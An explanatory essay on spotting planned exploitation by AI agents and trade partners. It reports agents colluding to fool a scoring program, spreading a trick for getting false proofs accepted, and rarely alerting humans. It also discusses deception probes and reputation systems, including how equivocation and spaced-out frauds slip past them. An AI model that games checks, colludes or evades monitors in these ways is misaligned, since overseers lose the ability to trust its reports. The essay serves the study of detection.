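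Self-interest can explain much of this cooperation, since one good way to fool the scoring would have helped everyone. METR had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The categories overlap, and METR didn't check the classifications closely.

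The better evidence comes from agents whose own results no longer depended on helping the others. Some set up programs to send the group information after they had finished their tasks. One reasoned that it would never see the results but that leaving the program would be altruistic. This is close to the test in which seller A has already been paid. Many of the volunteers for risky experiments are less convincing examples, because they believed the scoring would disqualify them anyway and so had little to lose.

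Some agents may have helped only because another agent told them to. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks it made the agents more deferential by training them to work as assistants to a coordinating agent. One agent in METR's records wrote, "We should obey collective." A SharedPlan requires agents to intend that the group succeed, but an agent can carry out whatever assignment it reads without that intention.

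Cooperation also broke down at times. One agent proposed a step with serious consequences, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead. Another came up with an experiment that many agents joined, but deleted its own version shortly before finishing because keeping it might have lowered its score.

The small teams are the strongest case for a shared plan, because their members had different roles, covered for each other and waited for permission. The case is weaker for all 700 attackers as a group. A group that size could still have a SharedPlan, which doesn't require every member to know the whole plan. But many agents joined whatever work was under way without much thought, and METR warns that the AI models it used to read the records may have exaggerated how coordinated the agents were.

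### Cheats and whistleblowers among 100 agents

In a Google DeepMind study released in September 2026, a group of agents split over cheating. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that had 71 mathematical problems to solve. They could send messages and read each other's accepted proofs in a shared library, and they had instructions not to cheat.

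The agents had correctly solved 37 problems when one of them discovered how to get false proofs accepted. Within about 27 minutes, the method had spread and been used on the remaining 34. About 9% of the agents became cheats, and another 5% started out honest but later joined them. About 24% became whistleblowers, and 62% never noticed.

The cheats had little reason to help each other, because the first accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else. The system automatically added every accepted proof to the library, so agents could copy the method without anyone choosing to share it. Some passed it on in private messages, which looks more like help. But Kumari reports that the cheats didn't divide up the work or try to rescue a failing partner, so imitation and a common incentive are enough to explain most of what they did.

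The whistleblowers behaved more like people with a joint goal. One found the false proofs after losing a difficult problem. It warned other agents, filed bug reports and stopped working until someone restored the system's integrity. Another confirmed the flaw, announced it on the public board and left. Cohen and Levesque hold that a member who learns that the group can no longer reach its goal should do this. The Indian Express article *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* also mentions boycotts, which would require some joint planning. The whistleblowers couldn't remove false proofs or punish anyone, so they had no way to stop the cheating.

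In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none alerted one. This may be partly because of how the groups formed. Anderson points out that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find the hidden message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. DeepMind gave the board and the library to all 100 agents, including those that would object.

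### Copies that act alike

Agents can also act together because they are copies of the same model and respond to the same situation in the same way. Anthropic found many examples. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

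According to Anthropic, the agents in that game defected simultaneously because copies with similar instructions and information tend to make the same choice. An observer might suspect a secret agreement, but the agents were defecting against each other, which a group planning for its own benefit would be unlikely to do.

If copies defect against an outsider instead, they may all profit, and the two explanations are harder to tell apart. Suppose five unrelated sellers each have a 10% chance of cheating a buyer each week. If they decide independently, all five will cheat in the same week only once in 100,000 weeks, so a buyer who sees this has good reason to suspect a conspiracy. But if the five are copies that always decide alike, it will happen in one week out of ten without any conspiracy.

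Similarity explains identical actions better than it explains different actions that fit together. Sellers that post the same price, or agents that all copy one trick, may just be responding alike. Similarity less easily explains how one OpenAI agent restored a file while another was away, or how agents held back because a teammate had asked them to. About 95% of the agents in that incident were copies of a single model, which may help explain why so many joined the attack within hours, but not how they divided the work.

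Copies of a model don't automatically share goals. Anthropic told three copies to convert the same program, each into a different programming language. They quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and sabotaged each other's work. Copies of Mythos 5 eventually reached a truce in 98% of these conflicts, while the older models mostly settled them by force or not at all. In DeepMind's study, 100 agents running on one model included both cheats and whistleblowers. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that each agent had been given its own mathematical persona, which may have contributed to the split.

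An experimenter could test whether copies of a model share a plan or only a habit by changing one thing at a time. Cutting off messages should disrupt a plan that depends on them, but not a shared habit. Giving each copy different information, or replacing some copies with another company's model, should disrupt the habit more than the plan. Cutting off messages isn't a decisive test, because copies may need very few messages to form a plan. METR noticed that the OpenAI agents often understood messages that seemed far too brief, perhaps because they were the same model working on similar tasks.

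The difference may matter less to the victim. Anderson considers failures shared by copies of a model less dangerous than a coordinated conspiracy, but thinks AI companies underestimate these failures. A buyer might split a $5,000 prepayment equally among five sellers so that one dishonest seller can take only $1,000. If all five run on the same model, the buyer could still lose all $5,000 in one day, even if the sellers never communicate.

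## Can a partner's actions reveal the plan in time?

A buyer that has received twenty orders on time has some reason to trust the seller. How much depends on what a dishonest seller would have done with the same orders. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the exact amount.

Suppose the buyer starts out 50% sure that the seller is honest, and that honest sellers always deliver. If an exploitative seller delivers each order with probability q, then after n good deliveries the probability that the seller is honest is

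1 ÷ (1 + qⁿ)

| Chance that an exploiter cheats on each order | After 5 good deliveries | After 20 good deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| **40%** | 93% | over 99.9% |
| **10%** | 63% | 89% |
| **1%** | 51% | 55% |
| **0%** | 50% | 50% |

A good record is evidence of honesty only to the extent that exploiters would have been likely to behave badly by then. In the bottom row, exploiters behave perfectly while orders are small, so the buyer learns nothing from small deliveries, however many there are. The enemy adviser in Sobel's model builds up this kind of record by telling the truth until a question is important enough to lie about.

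A flawless record can even count slightly against a seller. Suppose honest sellers lose 2% of parcels, while exploiters handle their small orders so carefully that they lose none. After twenty perfect deliveries, the probability that the seller is honest falls from 50% to 40%. The effect is probably small in practice, because many honest sellers are careful too.

The buyer learns most from orders that would tempt an exploiter, but has to risk the price of the order to do so. If exploiters cheat on half of all $2,000 orders, one honest delivery at that price raises the probability that the partner is honest to 67%, which is higher than after twenty honest deliveries in the 1% row.

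### The last deceptive point

In computer science, plan recognition means working out an agent's goal from its steps so far. One common method ranks the possible goals by how well the observed steps would serve each one, on the assumption that agents don't waste effort. In *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), Masters and Sardina used this method to find routes that hide a traveller's destination for as long as possible.

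For each possible goal, their observer takes the shortest distance from the traveller's current position to the goal and subtracts the shortest distance from the start to the goal. The lower the difference, the more probable the goal.

Suppose a van sets out for warehouse A, with warehouse B as a decoy. Both are 10 km from the depot and 6 km from each other. When the van is 4 km from B and 7 km from A, the differences are 4 − 10 = −6 for B and 7 − 10 = −3 for A, so the observer thinks it is going to B. The van then turns towards A along the road between the warehouses. Halfway along, it is 3 km from each, both differences are −7, and the observer can't choose between them. After that, A is always the more probable goal.

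Masters and Sardina call this the last deceptive point. Their formula for how close to the real goal it can be is

(c + a − b) ÷ 2

where a and b are the distances from the start to the real goal and to the decoy, and c is the distance between the two goals. Here it gives (6 + 10 − 10) ÷ 2 = 3 km, so no route can keep the observer guessing beyond that point. If there are several decoys, the one that gives the smallest result sets the limit.

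When both goals are equally far from the start, the observer's warning is half the distance between them. The printer-parts buyer therefore gets little warning, because filling the bulk order and stealing the prepayment are very close together. Both plans include twenty good deliveries, a quote and a payment, and they differ only when the goods should ship. The buyer has already paid by then, so the last deceptive point comes too late to protect the prepayment.

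Some frauds need steps that honest trade doesn't. A seller that wants a repair firm's customer records must first get access to them, for example by asking for a login that delivering parts doesn't require. Such a request doesn't fit the goal of selling parts, and it comes before the theft, so the firm has a chance to refuse.

Deception can also take little extra effort. Masters and Sardina tested different kinds of route on 50 problems, set on video-game maps with three added decoys. They measured how many routes were still deceptive at various distances along the stretch where deception was possible. A route counted as deceptive if some false goal looked at least as likely as the real one.

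| Route | Average length | Deceptive halfway | Deceptive at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shortest** | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| **To the decoy first** | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| **Cheapest that always deceives** | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

Completely deceptive routes were only 15% longer than the shortest routes. The shortest routes misled the observer 40% of the time at the halfway mark, even though they weren't meant to deceive. An observer that treats every ambiguous step as suspicious will therefore accuse many honest agents.

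Such routes mislead people as well as software. In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), researchers showed people part of a route and asked them to guess its destination. Masters and Sardina's method misled them significantly more than a baseline did. But Masters and Sardina point out that a person sees through the decoy as soon as the traveller reaches it and doesn't stop, whereas the software remains fooled until later.

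Their observer also doesn't expect deception, and they accept that one who met the same traveller repeatedly would probably adapt. A suspicious observer can discount steps that a deceiver would also take, but doing so doesn't reveal what the traveller will do. Masters and Sardina cite the engineer João Hespanha, who suggests that an observer who doesn't know what to believe must decide as if it had seen nothing, which would put the printer-parts buyer back at 50%.

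Changing the environment can help more than watching a partner more closely. Sarah Keren and colleagues studied how to alter a map so that travellers must reveal their goals sooner. A market could similarly ask sellers for proof of stock before a buyer pays. Honest sellers can easily provide it, while a fraudulent seller has to forge it or buy the goods. But Masters and Sardina warn that such changes can also help a deceiver, because a step that clearly points to one goal makes a more convincing decoy.

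### How good conduct on small trades hides fraud

Many buyers rely on a reputation score rather than the full record. Suppose a seller completes 19 honest trades of $1 each and then cheats on one of $20. Its score is 19/20, or 95%, if every trade counts equally, but 19/39, or 49%, if trades are weighted by value. The weighted score gives later buyers a much better warning, but it doesn't help the buyer who lost the $20, because the seller had 100% on both measures just before the fraud.

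Only one of the systems Kerr and Cohen tested weights sales by value, and it can also stop a large fraud before it happens. Each seller has a balance of trust units, and the market operator blocks any sale that the seller doesn't have enough units to cover, so a few $1 sales won't qualify a seller for a much larger one. But new sellers need some units to begin with, and a cheat can get another starting balance by opening a new account.

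Delays in feedback also give sellers an opportunity to cheat. In Kerr and Cohen's simulated market, buyers took 14 days to discover a fraud. Some sellers traded honestly for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then opened new accounts. They earned more than honest sellers under three of the five systems, though only 1% more under one of them. Sirur and Muller (2022) conclude in *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies* that this kind of attack suits a seller about to leave the market.

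Good experiences with a seller can also make a buyer slower to react when the seller cheats. A system called TRAVOS lets buyers ignore other people's reports about a seller once they have dealt with it often enough themselves. In simulation, sellers that cheated only on large sales profited most under TRAVOS, and much less under Jøsang and Ismail's *Beta Reputation System* (2002), which combines everyone's reports. Kerr and Cohen think TRAVOS buyers missed warnings from others and had to discover the cheating themselves. However, all the reports in this simulation were honest, and ignoring them would be more useful in a market where some buyers lie.

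ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) identify a more basic problem, which is that these scores treat a trader's chance of behaving well as fixed over time. A common remedy is a forgetting factor, which gives old trades less weight than new ones. For example, if each new trade reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, and a seller with 100 honest trades starts to cheat, those honest trades count for less with each new trade.

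| After 100 honest trades | Score without forgetting | Score with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| **1 fraud** | 99% | 90% |
| **5 frauds in a row** | 95% | 59% |
| **1 fraud, then 22 honest trades** | 99% | 99% |

Forgetting old trades exposes a run of frauds much sooner, but it has three drawbacks. An honest seller's score drops to 90% as soon as a single parcel is lost. A thousand good trades carry about as much weight as ten. And a seller can cheat on every twenty-third trade and still have a score of about 99% before each fraud. If the system counts trades equally regardless of their value, 22 orders of $40 are enough to restore the score after a $5,000 theft.

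### Noticing a change of strategy

Other methods watch for the moment when a partner starts to behave differently. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents*, describe an algorithm called DriftER that works as follows:

1. It observes the opponent for a while and learns a model of its behaviour.
2. In each round, it predicts what will happen next and records whether it was right.
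3. It estimates its error rate and calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true rate.
4. If the top of this range rises several times in a row, it concludes that the opponent has changed strategy and starts learning again.

DriftER waits for several rises because a single wrong prediction may just reflect a mistake by the opponent. If an opponent makes mistakes in 10% of rounds, three in a row will happen by chance only once in a thousand tries. A few wrong predictions in a row therefore make a change almost certain, which is useful when each one does little harm. The printer-parts buyer would have to lose several prepayments to reach the same certainty.

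The algorithm also has to keep trying moves that no longer look best. Otherwise, a change in the opponent's strategy may not affect anything the algorithm observes, a problem Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call "shadowing". For example, a buyer that places only $40 orders can't notice that the seller would now cheat on a large one.

An exploitative plan might not involve a change of strategy. For example, a seller might always deliver small orders but keep the money for large ones without delivering them. DriftER could learn this rule only by observing some large orders. It also assumes that the opponent won't switch strategies during learning, but a patient exploiter can wait until the learning is over.

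Related methods don't detect the plan any earlier. BPR+, an algorithm described in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), detects a new strategy from a drop in its own results, so it has already lost something by then. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), an agent used a neural network to estimate how cooperative its opponent was. The network needed several games to do this, and its accuracy fell when the opponent switched quickly, because the opponent might have changed again by the time the agent adjusted. The agent still earned more than one that always cooperated. Late detection limits the damage from a partner that plans to exploit repeatedly, but it can't undo a single large theft.

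In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for the strategies of language models. They trained it on 10,000 artificial ten-round games to recognise four strategies: always cooperating, always defecting, tit-for-tat, and "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move that worked and changes one that didn't. They then applied it to 1,800 games of the prisoner's dilemma between models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

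The classifier's four strategies don't include cooperating first and exploiting later. Adding it as a fifth wouldn't provide a warning, since a player that plans to defect in round ten makes the same moves for nine rounds as one that always cooperates. Against a cooperative partner, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift also always cooperate, apart from occasional random errors, so the classifier can tell three of its four strategies apart only by those errors. The models in the study knew that the games had ten rounds, and in most conditions they defected more in the last two than in the first eight. A classifier could detect that pattern afterwards, and an operator could use it to predict how the same model will end its next game.

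The study also shows that behaviour at one level of stakes may be a poor guide to behaviour at another. Every model cooperated less when Huynh and colleagues divided all the payoffs by ten, although this doesn't change which move is best. A buyer would fear the opposite pattern, with less cooperation at higher stakes. But the stakes never rose within a game, so no player could build trust when little was at stake and exploit it when the stakes were higher.

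### Requests that come before the harm

Before an agent can exploit its partner, it usually needs the partner to become more vulnerable, and it may have to ask for the change. The printer-parts seller might ask the buyer to pay the full price in advance, which increases what the buyer can lose. It might also ask to move the sale off a platform that offers refunds, which makes the buyer's money harder to recover, or ask the buyer to sign an exclusive contract and drop its other suppliers, which makes it harder to leave. In So Long Sucker, Gemini had to persuade other players to hand over their chips for "safekeeping" before it could keep them. In Vending-Bench Arena, Fable 5's plan to control a competitor depended on becoming its supplier.

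These signs appear before the exploitation, so they are more useful than a first defection, but honest partners make the same requests. A small manufacturer may need a deposit to buy materials, and many sellers would like to avoid a platform's fees.

Suppose that 10 sellers in 1,000 plan to exploit their customers. Eight of those 10 ask for a large prepayment, and so do 99 of the 990 honest sellers. Only 8 of the 107 sellers that ask are exploiters, so a buyer that treated every request as proof of fraud would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

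Combining signs makes exploiters easier to identify. If half of the exploiters that want a prepayment also ask to leave the platform, and only 2% of the honest sellers do, about 4 exploiters and 2 honest sellers make both requests, so the chance of fraud among them is about two in three. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the two requests as independent among honest sellers. An honest seller that is short of cash has reason to want both a deposit and the lower fees of trading off the platform.

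A warning that is usually false can still be worth acting on. With a 7.5% chance of losing $5,000, the buyer's expected loss is about $375, so it should refuse the prepayment unless the bulk order would save it more than about $400 if the seller is honest. The buyer can also suggest smaller instalments. A seller that needs money for materials could probably accept, while an exploiter that accepted would lose most of its gain. But a patient exploiter could still accept, then ask for the prepayment again in three months.

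If buyers rely on a fixed list of warning signs, exploiters will learn to avoid them. For example, an exploiter could offer a bulk discount and wait for the buyer to propose the large order. The discount increases the buyer's exposure, but almost every wholesaler offers one, so it reveals little about the seller's plan. The seller's private messages and reasoning might reveal more, if anyone can read them.

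### How language-model agents come to trust

Whether AI agents notice what a partner's actions reveal depends on how closely they watch. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured this in a game where four agents must escape from a room. Each knows the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles, and an agent has to enter all four answers as a password. An agent can rely on its teammates' answers or spend one of its four coins to check one. A wrong password kills the agent that enters it. If nobody enters a password, the game kills an agent at random.

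Three of the agents were copies of the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that determined when its answer was wrong. Chen counted how often the three copies checked their teammates' puzzles and compared this with the count for copies that had no memory of earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game, excluding games in which the scripted agent was wrong.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
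|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| **GPT-5.1** | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable scripted partner, the four larger models reduced their checking by about 60% to 85%, but most of the reduction was in checks on the other copies of the same model. Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed only 3% of its checks at the scripted partner even without memory, so nearly all of its reduction was in checks on other teammates. Chen interprets the reduction as trust in the reliable partner, but the models seem to have learned that the team as a whole was working well.

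Agents could also lose trust in a partner. When the partner was right for three games and then wrong in the next two, Opus increased its checks from 1.3 to 2.5 per game, and Sonnet from 2.2 to 2.9. After a single failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on the partner that had failed, while the two Claude models kept checking the whole team. The agents had to infer that an answer was wrong from a disagreement between teammates or from the death of an agent that entered the password.

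Trust recovered more slowly than it had first grown, and the recovery depended on the timing of the failures. After two failures in a row at the start, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner. When the two failures came in games one and five, the share was 24%, about the same as after one failure. Chen suggests that the agents carry a short summary of the past, in which two failures look like a pattern only if they occur together. If so, an exploiter could draw less suspicion by spacing out its frauds, just as it could with a forgetting factor.

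A good start also made some models react less to later failures. In the last three games, Opus aimed 55% of its checks at a partner that had failed in the first two games, but only 39% at one that had three good games before its two failures. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the reverse, aiming more of their checks at the partner that had broken a good record. That is the better response to an exploitative plan, in which the good record comes first. These differences between models are tentative because the samples are small, with ten runs for each pattern of failures and five for the reliable partner.

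In this game, Gemini 2.5 Flash made the most checks and had the lowest score in every condition. Only 44% of its agents survived in the games with failures, and 99% of the deaths happened because nobody entered a password. GPT-5.1 made the fewest checks in those games and had the highest score in every condition. Chen concludes that agents shouldn't simply check as much as possible, and that developers can measure how a model extends trust before they release it.

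The scripted partner made mistakes on a schedule, though, and had nothing to gain from them. If the only question is whether a partner is competent, a run of right answers is good evidence that it is, and an agent can reasonably check less. But an exploiter would wait for the checks to stop before cheating. Against such a partner, an agent does better to base its checking on what it could lose as well as on the partner's record. A $50 inspection that reliably prevents a $5,000 theft pays for itself if the chance of theft is above 1%, and twenty honest $40 orders are weak evidence that the chance is lower than that.

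## Can words or internal states reveal the plan?

The printer-parts seller acts honestly until it keeps the $5,000, so its actions give the buyer little warning. But it also writes messages, and if it runs on a language model, it may write out private reasoning too, and researchers can measure its internal states. The buyer sees only the messages it receives, while the platform can compare messages from thousands of trades. The developer of the seller's model may also have access to its reasoning and internal states.

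### Signs of betrayal in messages

Players of Diplomacy, the board game that CICERO played, often help an ally for many turns and then attack without warning. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) looked for signs of a coming attack in 249 online games between people. In one game, Austria answered an ally's proposal with "Sounds like a perfect plan!" and then invaded that ally's territory.

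The researchers matched each friendship that ended in betrayal with a lasting one of similar length at a similar stage of the game. They used only messages from the period when both players still seemed friendly. Future betrayers wrote more positively than players in lasting friendships, and they talked less about future plans than their victims did. They were slightly more polite than their victims overall, but became less polite as the attack approached.

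A classifier based on such signs was right 57% of the time about whether a friendship would last or end in betrayal. Always guessing that it would last would have been right 52% of the time. If the classifier is equally accurate for both outcomes, its warning would raise an estimated 1% chance of betrayal to only 1.3%.

A second classifier was used to predict when a betrayal would come by identifying the season just before the last friendly move. Only 14% of seasons were of this kind. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that were right with the share of target seasons it caught, was 0.31. Raising an alarm every season would have scored 0.25.

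Niculae and colleagues point out that the victims failed to see the betrayals coming, but this doesn't show that the classifier reads messages better than people do. They selected friendships in which the victim kept helping until the attack, so a player who noticed the signs and attacked first wouldn't be in the sample as a victim.

Verbal signs that precede a betrayal may not come from a plan to betray. Niculae and colleagues suggest that a betrayer may use politeness to deceive, but also that a partner's rude requests may make the friendship less valuable and lead to the betrayal. Signs that predict betrayal by people may also fail to predict it by language models, which tend to be polite and positive with almost everyone.

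Lies are also rare, even in Diplomacy, a game known for them. Denis Peskov and colleagues (2020) collected twelve games in which the players labelled their own messages as true or false. Only 842 of 17,289 messages, or 4.9%, contained lies, and 286 of those were lies about moves. A detector that labelled every message true would be about 95% accurate but would catch no lies.

### Comparing an offer with its incentives

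A detector can also ignore a message's tone and ask what its sender could gain if the recipient believed it. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built one for Diplomacy that works as follows:

1. A program converts a message into a proposal, which states what the sender wants the recipient to do and what the sender promises to do in return.
2. The part of CICERO that evaluates positions estimates how well each player would do if the sender kept the promise, if it broke the promise, and if the recipient ignored the proposal.
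3. The detector calculates three differences from these estimates, called bait, switch and edge.
4. A classifier combines the three numbers with the wording of the message and decides whether the message is deceptive. The researchers trained it on messages that players had labelled.

Bait is what the recipient gains by accepting if the sender keeps its promise. Switch is how much worse off the recipient is if it accepts and the sender breaks the promise. Edge is what a sender that means to cheat gains if the recipient accepts. The table applies these terms to the printer-parts case, assuming the buyer saves $10 on a small order and $600 on the bulk order if the goods arrive.

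| | $40 order | $5,000 order |
|---|---|---|
| **Bait** | $10 | $600 |
| **Switch** | $10 + $40 = $50 | $600 + $5,000 = $5,600 |
| **Edge** | $40 | $5,000 |

All three numbers jump when the seller proposes the bulk order, before the buyer pays. Most methods that watch a partner's moves would react only after the theft. But the numbers would be the same if an honest seller made the same offer. They measure the opportunity to cheat, so the detector has to infer the seller's intention from the wording and from what it learned in training.

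Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 of Peskov's messages, which contained 80 lies. They compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that received the message, the state of the board and CICERO's prediction of the sender's moves.

| Method | Lies caught | True messages flagged | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incentive-based detector** | 19 of 80 | 1 | 95% |
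| **Llama, judging directly** | 44 of 80 | 412 | about 10% |

The detector's only false alarm was a message from Germany to Russia. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia but kept its word.

The detector missed 61 lies, 41 of which contained no proposal that it could analyse. When the researchers corrected its readings of messages by hand, it caught 30% of the lies instead of 24%. In a larger set of games between people and CICERO, the detector flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers judged 73% of those to be deceptive. The reviewers compared the senders' promises with their moves, so some of these senders may have meant what they said and changed their minds later.

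A platform could use this method as Wongkamjan and colleagues intend, to make a buyer stop and check before accepting a risky offer. The platform would need good estimates of what both sides stand to gain, but a market has no equivalent of CICERO to supply them. The detector also looks only one move ahead, so a cheap order that the seller will fill honestly gives it nothing to flag, even if the seller is using that order to prepare a later fraud.

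### How AI agents judge what others tell them

The buyer may itself be an AI agent that has to decide whom to believe. Anthropic tested this situation with a listener that made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decisions. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict other scouts' reports.

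As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5's routing accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better. However, the scout never built trust by telling the truth before it started to lie. If it had been truthful until the most important decision, the listener would have had no earlier contradiction to learn from. And the printer-parts buyer can't compare reports, because it has only one source of information about whether the seller will ship.

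Greater suspicion would not be enough, because agents also need to believe accurate warnings. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, and individual agents held the facts that would have corrected the mistake. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. A buyer that had discovered a seller's fraud might similarly struggle to convince others that knew only the seller's good record.

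Friendly conversation can make an agent easier to persuade. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues had two copies of a model make small talk for three turns. One copy then argued against the answer the other would normally give to a disputed question. The researchers used the same argument with and without the small talk. On one set of questions, the listener changed its answer about 16 to 18 percentage points more often after small talk, averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. On questions comparing politicians, the increase was 5 to 10 points.

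These models are older. The comparison was with no earlier conversation, so part of the effect may come from having any conversation rather than from trust. In games where the models could invest up to $100,000 with a partner, some styles of small talk raised the amount they invested and others lowered it. DeepSeek invested noticeably less after friendly conversation when the stakes were high.

Buyl and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire about their trust in their partner. Across 24 ways of building trust, higher ratings didn't go with greater openness to persuasion. The correlations ranged from −0.34 to 0.13, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. An operator therefore can't tell whether its agent has become too trusting by asking how much it trusts its partner.

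### Reading a model's activations

A developer can look for signs of lying inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total, z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and −0.4 and a constant of −1. The total is 1.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 1, which the probe converts to a 73% chance of deception. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on texts they have labelled as honest or deceptive, without changing the language model.

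How well probes detect deception depends on the model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise deceptive arguments for wrong answers. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70% to 80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason. The researchers also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate activation patterns that indicated deception, depending on the model. A probe that has learned only some of these patterns may miss deception that appears in others.

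In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used a text version of the game of the same name to study deception that serves a longer-term goal. Most players are crewmates, who do simple tasks around a map, and a few are secret impostors, who try to eliminate them (*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). The players meet from time to time to discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to throw out. An impostor therefore has to seem helpful while it attacks the group.

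*Among Us* reports that newer models trained by reinforcement learning were no better at detecting deception in this game than older ones. Probes that read a model's activations were more effective. The researchers trained these probes on simple factual questions, after telling the model to pretend to be honest or dishonest. A post introducing *Among Us* reports that the probes also worked very well in the game, although the training questions were unrelated to it.

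Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the recent tests in *Telling FIBS*. They trained linear probes and several more complex kinds on about 153,000 transcripts. In about half of these, the model's output contradicts what it has good reason to believe. That reason is usually a fact given earlier in the transcript. The researchers then tested the probes on agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task during ordinary work.

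They borrow a technique from *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. After each action, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fill in the answer "No" for the agent. The probe measures how much the activations look like those of a model that is lying. They then repeat this with "Yes" and compare the two scores.

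AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of tasks, compared with 97.7% for the best language-model monitor that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. Probes also cost far less to run.

### False alarms and missed lies

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector is useful, because honest messages greatly outnumber lies. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements had an AUROC of 97.9%. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases when set to wrongly flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when set to wrongly flag 1%.

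Suppose a platform uses a detector with these error rates to check one quote from each of 1,000 sellers, 10 of which are lying. At the 2% setting, the detector would catch about 6 liars and accuse about 20 honest sellers. At the 1% setting, it would catch 2 liars and accuse 10 honest sellers. If the detector checked 20 messages from each seller at the 2% setting and its errors were independent, it would accuse a third of the honest sellers at least once.

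*AgentDecept* gave transcripts from Gemini agents to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used a probe to read that model's activations rather than those of the agent that lied. A platform could do this without access to a seller's model. But the second model receives only the transcript, so the probe can't detect an intention that the agent never expressed.

A probe on an agent's activations can sometimes detect when the agent is lying about its goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on models that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest answers, although nothing in the text distinguished them.

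The probe did less well with some other goals. Its AUROC was above 90% for five of the eight models tested, between 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for one that had learned to underperform at mathematics. A simpler measure, how likely the model was to admit that it hadn't answered truthfully, did about as well on average. An earlier study by Cooney and colleagues, which used seven of the same models, had found probes ineffective, so the results seem to depend heavily on how researchers train the probes.

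### When every early statement is true

During the twenty small orders, the printer-parts seller might truthfully write "Your parcel shipped this morning" each time. A lie probe should give that statement a low score, even if the seller plans to cheat the buyer later. Hollinsworth and colleagues say they don't try to detect deceptive intentions or statements that are true but misleading.

Their agent tests also provide little evidence about early warning, because the scoring counted every step before an agent began its side task as honest, even though the agent already had its secret instructions. An alarm during that period therefore counted as a mistake. In their example episode, the probe's score crossed the alarm threshold just as the side task began.

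Deceivers often avoid outright lies. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) notes that some top Diplomacy players deceive others without ever saying anything untrue. According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), earlier research found that language models playing impostors in Among Us relied on equivocation (vague or evasive statements) rather than lies. When *AgentDecept* expanded its target from false statements alone to include concealment and equivocation, the share of cases caught at the 2% setting fell from 56.8% to 35.9%.

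The seller's first lie may still come early enough to help the buyer. If a seller who already plans to keep the money writes "We'll ship on Friday once you pay", that promise is a lie told before the buyer has paid. But the seller could instead write "We ask for payment in advance on bulk orders", which is true and may be enough to persuade the buyer to pay.

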